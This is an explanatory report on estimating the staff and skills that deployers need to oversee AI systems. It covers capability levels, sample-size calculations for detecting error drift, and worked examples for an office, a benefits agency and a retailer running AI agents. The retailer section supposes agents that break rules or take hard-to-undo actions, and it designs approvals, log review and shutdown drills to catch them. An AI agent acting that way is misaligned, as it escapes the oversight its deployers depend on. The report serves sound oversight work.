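A small council needs to know how much work checking an AI system would take before it can decide whether to share an analyst or not use AI. There is no published staffing figure, but a deployer can estimate its own. It first has to decide which oversight tasks it must be able to do without waiting for anyone else, then calculate how many cases its staff must review to notice the faults that matter.

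### Five capability levels

The experience of hospitals, public IT projects, banks and nuclear operators suggests five levels of in-house capability, each including the abilities of the levels below it. Nobody has tested whether organisations at higher levels have fewer failures.

| Level | Skills | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependent on the vendor | Use the product and report faults | The ordinary screens and a support line | Users can reject an output |
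| 2. Informed buyer | Specify the work, question the vendor's figures, read the contract | Test results, release notes, notice of changes | A named owner can refuse or cancel the purchase |
| 3. Independent tester | Recognise right answers; draw samples and interpret them | All outputs, including those nobody flagged; a way to run old cases | Staff can block an update and switch the system off |
| 4. Able to diagnose and correct | Read logs; understand how the product connects to the deployer's own systems | Full logs, version numbers, settings and permissions | Staff can change settings and permissions whenever the system is running |
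| 5. Able to replace the system | Do the work another way, or move it to another product | The deployer's data in usable form; exit rights; money for the change | Managers can end the contract without stopping the service |

| Level | What it can catch | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors a user can see, such as a letter with the wrong name | Patterns across cases; errors in outputs nobody reads |
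| 2 | Products that don't suit the work; misleading accuracy figures | Poor results on the deployer's own cases; later decline |
| 3 | Poor local results, drift and bad updates, if the sample is large enough | Causes; rare faults; kinds of error nobody has defined |
| 4 | Faults in the deployer's own set-up; unauthorised sequences of actions | Causes inside the model; faults that leave no trace in the logs |
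| 5 | Faults that show up against an alternative, including those the vendor won't repair | Faults that the alternative shares |

A deployer reaches a level only when it has the skills, access and authority. If the vendor won't let the benefits agency run old claims through the system or see its routine outputs, the agency stays at level 2 even if it has an excellent analyst. Access is a common problem in health care. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that only 11 of 25 respondents said their organisation had somewhere to test other companies' AI.

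Some researchers would ask less of deployers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer responsible for monitoring drift and has the adopting organisation check how safely a tool fits into its work. Under that division, many deployers could stop at level 2. But to detect drift, the developer would need the correct answers held by its customers, and the same paper warns that data often stays inside separate organisations.

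### What published readiness frameworks measure

Most existing scales rate how well an organisation adopts or builds AI. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) describes several, including one from the consultancy PwC that runs from "aware" to "transformational". *AI Application Operations* (2026) summarises Microsoft's scale, which starts with manual scripts and ends with models that retrain automatically. An agency that bought all its AI and checked it very well would score near the bottom of that scale, because it trains no models.

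The closest published equivalent comes from health care. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed guidance for hospitals and built a five-level scale called HAIRA. A hospital at the first level relies on vendors' claims and reacts to users' reports. At the second it has written criteria for choosing products and reviews their performance regularly, and at the third it can test them independently. The two scales largely agree through the third level. HAIRA's top two levels describe hospitals that develop their own AI and set standards for the industry, whereas a deployer that buys its AI has more use for someone who can read the system's logs.

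HAIRA scores a hospital in seven areas and takes the lowest score as its overall level. A hospital with a strong committee and thorough tests before launch therefore stays at level 2 if it has no monitoring. The rule suits oversight, because a fault persists if any step of the loop fails. The minimum level is less clear, because Hussein and colleagues call level 2 the "ideal minimum" for organisations that already use AI but link production use to level 3 in their scoring example. They list the teams a hospital needs at each level, but not how many people should be in them.

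### How many cases staff have to review

From level 3 upwards, much of the work consists of reviewing cases, and the amount depends mainly on how small a fault the deployer wants to notice. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions, such as the error rates before and after an update:

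n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of cases to review in each period.
- p₁ is the rate before the change, and p₂ is the rate after it. The deployer chooses the smallest change it wants to notice.
- z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.
- z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing the change if it is real.

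With these settings, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. For a fall in accuracy from 79% to 35%, like the one at UW Health, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3934 ÷ 0.1936, or about 16 cases. Smaller changes take far more work:

| Change | Cases to review per period | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 79% to 35% | 16 | 1.3 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 95 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 318 |

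A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* raises the first figure to 19 and barely changes the last. A deployer that already knows its normal error rate from months of samples needs fewer claims, because it only has to review the new period. About 480 claims would then be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

The usual statistical settings don't suit oversight very well. Naqvi and colleagues explain that 80% power became standard in behavioural research because its proponent treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. The reverse is closer to the truth for the benefits agency, where a false alarm takes a few days to investigate and a missed fault can delay hundreds of payments. If the agency accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm and only a 5% chance of missing a doubling, it would need about 1,240 claims per period instead of 1,140. Checking 9% more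 claims would let it miss a quarter as many faults, though monthly comparisons would produce two or three false alarms a year.

Staff who know the casework can detect some problems by reviewing far fewer claims. Suppose seasonal workers make 100 of the agency's 5,000 weekly claims, and an update raises the share of their claims that the system misroutes from 2% to 30%. The overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.56%. To detect that rise, the agency would have to review about 11,100 claims from before the update and as many from after it, and each sample is more than it receives in two weeks. A caseworker who suspected that seasonal workers were at risk could compare about 23 of their claims from before the update with 23 from after it.

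The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If the agency drew its claims in batches of 20, each from a single office, and claims within a batch were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), it would need almost twice as many claims.

### What a clean sample proves

A system that makes no errors in a sample may still make errors on other cases. If it fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without an error, a deployer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 is ln(20), rounded. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general bound, ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

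Even if the agency's caseworkers found no errors in 300 claims, the system could still be misrouting up to 1% of claims, or 50 a week. Kaur (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Finding no failures in 520 prompts, the size of one public test set, is good evidence against a failure that happens once in 100 prompts, but almost no evidence against one that happens once in 10,000.

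Kaur adds that the test cases have to resemble real use. Someone also has to look properly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for drug trials, advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

### A small office with a writing assistant

The next three examples rest on assumed figures, which a real deployer should replace with its own.

Twelve people at a surveying firm use an AI assistant to draft letters, and whoever sends a letter reads it first. That person usually knows the facts and can correct a mistake before it does harm. The firm should be an informed buyer (level 2), but it doesn't need an analyst.

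The office manager could be responsible for the tool. Reading the terms and settings, especially what happens to clients' data, might take four hours, and trying the assistant on 30 old letters at five minutes each would take another two and a half. Even if all 30 drafts were sound, the true failure rate could be as high as 10% by the rule of three, so staff would still have to read every draft. Two hours a month would then be enough for the manager to note the errors colleagues report and retry a few letters after an update. The total would be about 30 hours in the first year.

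A trade association could supply the checklist and the rules on confidential data, and the firm can leave tests of the underlying model to the vendor, but it has to find out for itself which AI tools its staff use. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 80% of workers used AI tools their employer had not approved. If one surveyor had set up such a tool to answer clients' emails by itself, nobody would be reading the replies before they were sent, and level 2 would no longer be enough.

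### The benefits agency

The agency needs to be able to test the system independently (level 3), since neither complaints nor caseworkers' daily work will reliably reveal errors. It doesn't need its own level 4 engineers if it can sort claims by hand while the vendor or a shared engineer looks for the cause of an error. Whether a deployer needs level 4 depends largely on whether it can wait for a diagnosis.

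Suppose the agency wants to notice quickly if the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. It knows its normal rate from tests before launch, so it samples 500 claims a week:

| Role | Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Re-sort 500 random claims without seeing the scores, at five minutes each | 42 |
| Analyst | Draw the sample, run the fixed set of old claims, interpret the results | 25 |
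| Contract manager | Read notices of changes and pursue the vendor | 7 |
| Senior owner | Review the results and decide what to do | 2 |
| Total | | 76 |

Oversight takes about two full-time staff. Sorting all 5,000 claims by hand would take 417 hours a week, so oversight uses 18% of the time the system could save.

In a normal week, the caseworkers would find about ten misrouted claims in the sample. The agency could open an inquiry whenever they found 17 or more, which would happen by chance in about one week in 40. If the true rate doubled, they would have a nearly 80% chance of finding at least 17 in the first week, and about a 95% chance of doing so within two weeks.

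Sampling 125 claims a week and pooling four weeks' results would save 31 hours a week, but the agency would notice a doubling in the misrouting rate about three weeks later, after roughly 300 more misrouted claims. Gaube and colleagues suggest combining scheduled reviews with extra ones after incidents and updates. The agency could therefore sample 500 claims a week for the first three months and for four weeks after each update, and 125 a week the rest of the time. It could also follow Dolin and colleagues in testing separately for changes in the incoming data and for falls in performance, of which only the second test needs caseworkers to re-sort claims.

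A hospital audit gives some idea of how much work is needed before launch. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two models at Stanford, one from Epic and one built in-house, that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. The audit covered three kinds of care and took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. Clinicians most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as obstacles to routine audits. The agency would probably need more than 115 hours, because re-sorting 1,140 claims to establish its normal error rate would alone take 95 hours.

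The agency could share the sampling method, the software, an engineer and legal advice with other agencies, but the caseworkers and the senior owner have to be its own. It should train a second person in the analyst's weekly routine, so that one resignation doesn't return the agency to level 2.

### A company whose agents change live systems

An online retailer lets AI agents change prices, correct stock records and release software fixes. They take 2,000 actions a day, of which 40 are hard to undo. A bad fix can take the shop offline within minutes, so the company can't wait for an outsider to find the cause. It needs level 4 whenever the agents are running.

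Tests before release can't provide enough protection. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running each test case several times and requiring a perfect score on rules about safety and authority. After a failure in live use, people who know the work write a new, permanent test case. Suppose the company has 60 test cases and runs each five times without a failure. Even if these counted as 300 independent tests, up to 1% of actions could still break the rules, or 20 of the 2,000 taken each day. Repeating a case gives less information than running a new one, so the real upper limit is higher than 1%.

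To be 95% confident of less than one forbidden action a year, the company would need about 2.2 million clean and realistic tests. It is far easier to remove the agents' power to take the worst actions and require approval for the rest of the 40. The weekly work might then look like this:

| Work | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Approve actions that are hard to undo | 40 a day, five minutes each | 23 |
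| Read samples of the agents' logs | 150 records, ten minutes each | 25 |
| Maintain the tests and permissions | Half of one engineer's time | 19 |
| Respond to alerts | Two a day, 30 minutes each | 7 |
| Practise shutting the agents down | Six people, half a day each quarter | 2 |
| Total | | 76 |

On these assumptions, the company needs the same number of hours as the benefits agency but more people with technical skill. Approvals can wait until morning, but someone has to be able to stop the agents at any hour. If each engineer is on call no more than one week in six, six engineers have to know the system. A smaller company could avoid the on-call rota by running its agents only in office hours.

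The company can hire outsiders to attack its agents. Kaur calculates that a skilled attack can provide far more evidence than an ordinary test if it would usually succeed against an unsafe system and fail against a safe one. A contractor could also watch the alerts at night, with written permission to switch the agents off. The company should decide for itself what the agents may do, because it knows which of its systems it could rebuild after a mistake.

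### What raises the requirement

These examples differ most in the severity, reversibility and speed of the harm. The more severe the harm, the smaller the rise in the error rate that the deployer needs to notice, and noticing a rise from 2% to 3% takes more than three times as many reviews as noticing a rise from 2% to 4%. If staff can't reverse an action, they have to check it beforehand. How quickly the harm occurs determines whether someone has to be on call.

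Overseeing more systems takes more work, because staff can learn little about one system from a sample of another's outputs. TechTarget describes a 2026 survey of more than 60 technology leaders at medium and large health systems. Some said their organisations spent 26% to 50% of IT staff time on managing and integrating AI vendors, and only 4% said they had enough IT staff and money to keep up that level of oversight. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that a central team monitor each ability of a model, such as summarising, across all its uses. That could save effort where many tools use the same model, but each department would still have to check the parts that only it uses.

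Frequent updates also add work, because a clean sample is evidence only about the version that produced it. After each update, the benefits agency spends about 125 extra hours on re-sorting over the following four weeks. If the vendor released an update every month, the agency could never return to its lighter routine. Digital Health Insights reports a prediction that nearly every product hospitals buy will soon contain AI that updates on the vendor's schedule.

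Checking answers takes longer and is less reliable when right and wrong are hard to tell apart. The Stanford team couldn't wait a year to see which patients died, so it asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or two years in primary care. In earlier studies, versions of that question had picked out between 12% and 93% of the patients who died. Small reviewing errors matter too. If the agency's caseworkers wrongly objected to 3% of correctly sorted claims, a sample of 500 would contain about 15 false errors as well as the ten real ones.

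### The power to stop, and a working fallback

Every level from the second upwards assumes that someone can stop using the system. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it would take an hour or less. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, and some respondents may not have known about a process that existed. However, a process is little use during an incident if the security staff don't know about it.

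It helps to agree on the conditions for stopping a system before anyone has a stake in the answer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions for an organisation's leaders, including what would cause them to shut the system down. The benefits agency could answer that 17 errors in a weekly sample would trigger an inquiry, and that a second such week in a row would shut the system down.

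An off switch is of little use if the work can't continue without the system. Sorting 5,000 claims a week by hand takes 11 people. If the agency had kept only the caseworkers who do the sampling, they could sort 500, and the backlog would grow by 4,500 a week. The agency might be able to pay simple renewals straight away and check some of them later. If these made up 60% of claims, five people could sort the remaining 2,000. The agency has to know in advance who those five are, and their managers must already have agreed to release them.

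Caseworkers also have to remember how to do the sorting themselves. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), most respondents said their organisations were letting staff skills erode or were not managing the problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI. The agency's weekly re-sorting already gives caseworkers that practice, as long as they take turns.

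Leaving a vendor permanently takes more preparation. Wang and Wang advise hospitals to agree in advance on the format of their returned data, their right to end the contract and a budget for the transition. A deployer needs this level 5 capability if people depend on the service and its vendor might fail, raise prices sharply or refuse to repair a fault.

### Are the levels too precise, or too strict?

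A numbered scale can make a rough judgement look like a measurement. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, avoid scores in their framework for public institutions. They developed it from two AI projects in a large school system. Both projects worked technically but stalled over matters such as approvals, access to data and a lack of staff to act on results. They found that a missing capability might block one project but only limit another to a pilot, and that two cases couldn't justify universal cut-offs.

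That criticism applies to the five levels as well. A software start-up might read logs expertly but have nobody who can recognise a correct benefits decision. It would be at level 2, although it can do much that other informed buyers can't. The staffing figures also depend on their assumptions. If re-sorting a claim took 15 minutes instead of five, the agency's caseworkers would need 125 hours a week, not 42. A deployer should therefore use the levels to identify which skill, access or authority it lacks, not to give its board a grade, and should recalculate the hours from its own records.

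The more serious objection is that a deployer that cannot reach the required level should not deploy the system at all. This rule would affect small organisations most, since they need almost as large a sample as big ones. A council with 200 claims a week would have to re-sort every claim for more than two weeks to collect the 480 it needs, which would cancel out the time the system saved. Ten councils using the same product could each re-sort 50 claims a week and pool the results, which would give them a large enough sample every week for about four hours' work per council. They would notice a fault in the shared product, but could easily miss a modest fault in a single council's forms.

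A deployer can also limit what it uses the system for. Legara and colleagues distinguish between institutions that are not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot and ready for broader use. The council might use the system to pull figures out of documents for a caseworker to confirm, but not to decide which claims to investigate.

Refusing to deploy a system can also harm claimants. If caseworkers misroute 5% of claims and the system misroutes 2%, claimants are better off with the system. But the council can know these error rates only if someone has tested both the caseworkers and the system on its claims. A borrowed analyst could run that test once, and a result like this would justify using the system until it is updated or the rules change. A council that can neither check a sample after that nor switch the system off should not use it to decide whose payments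 to delay.
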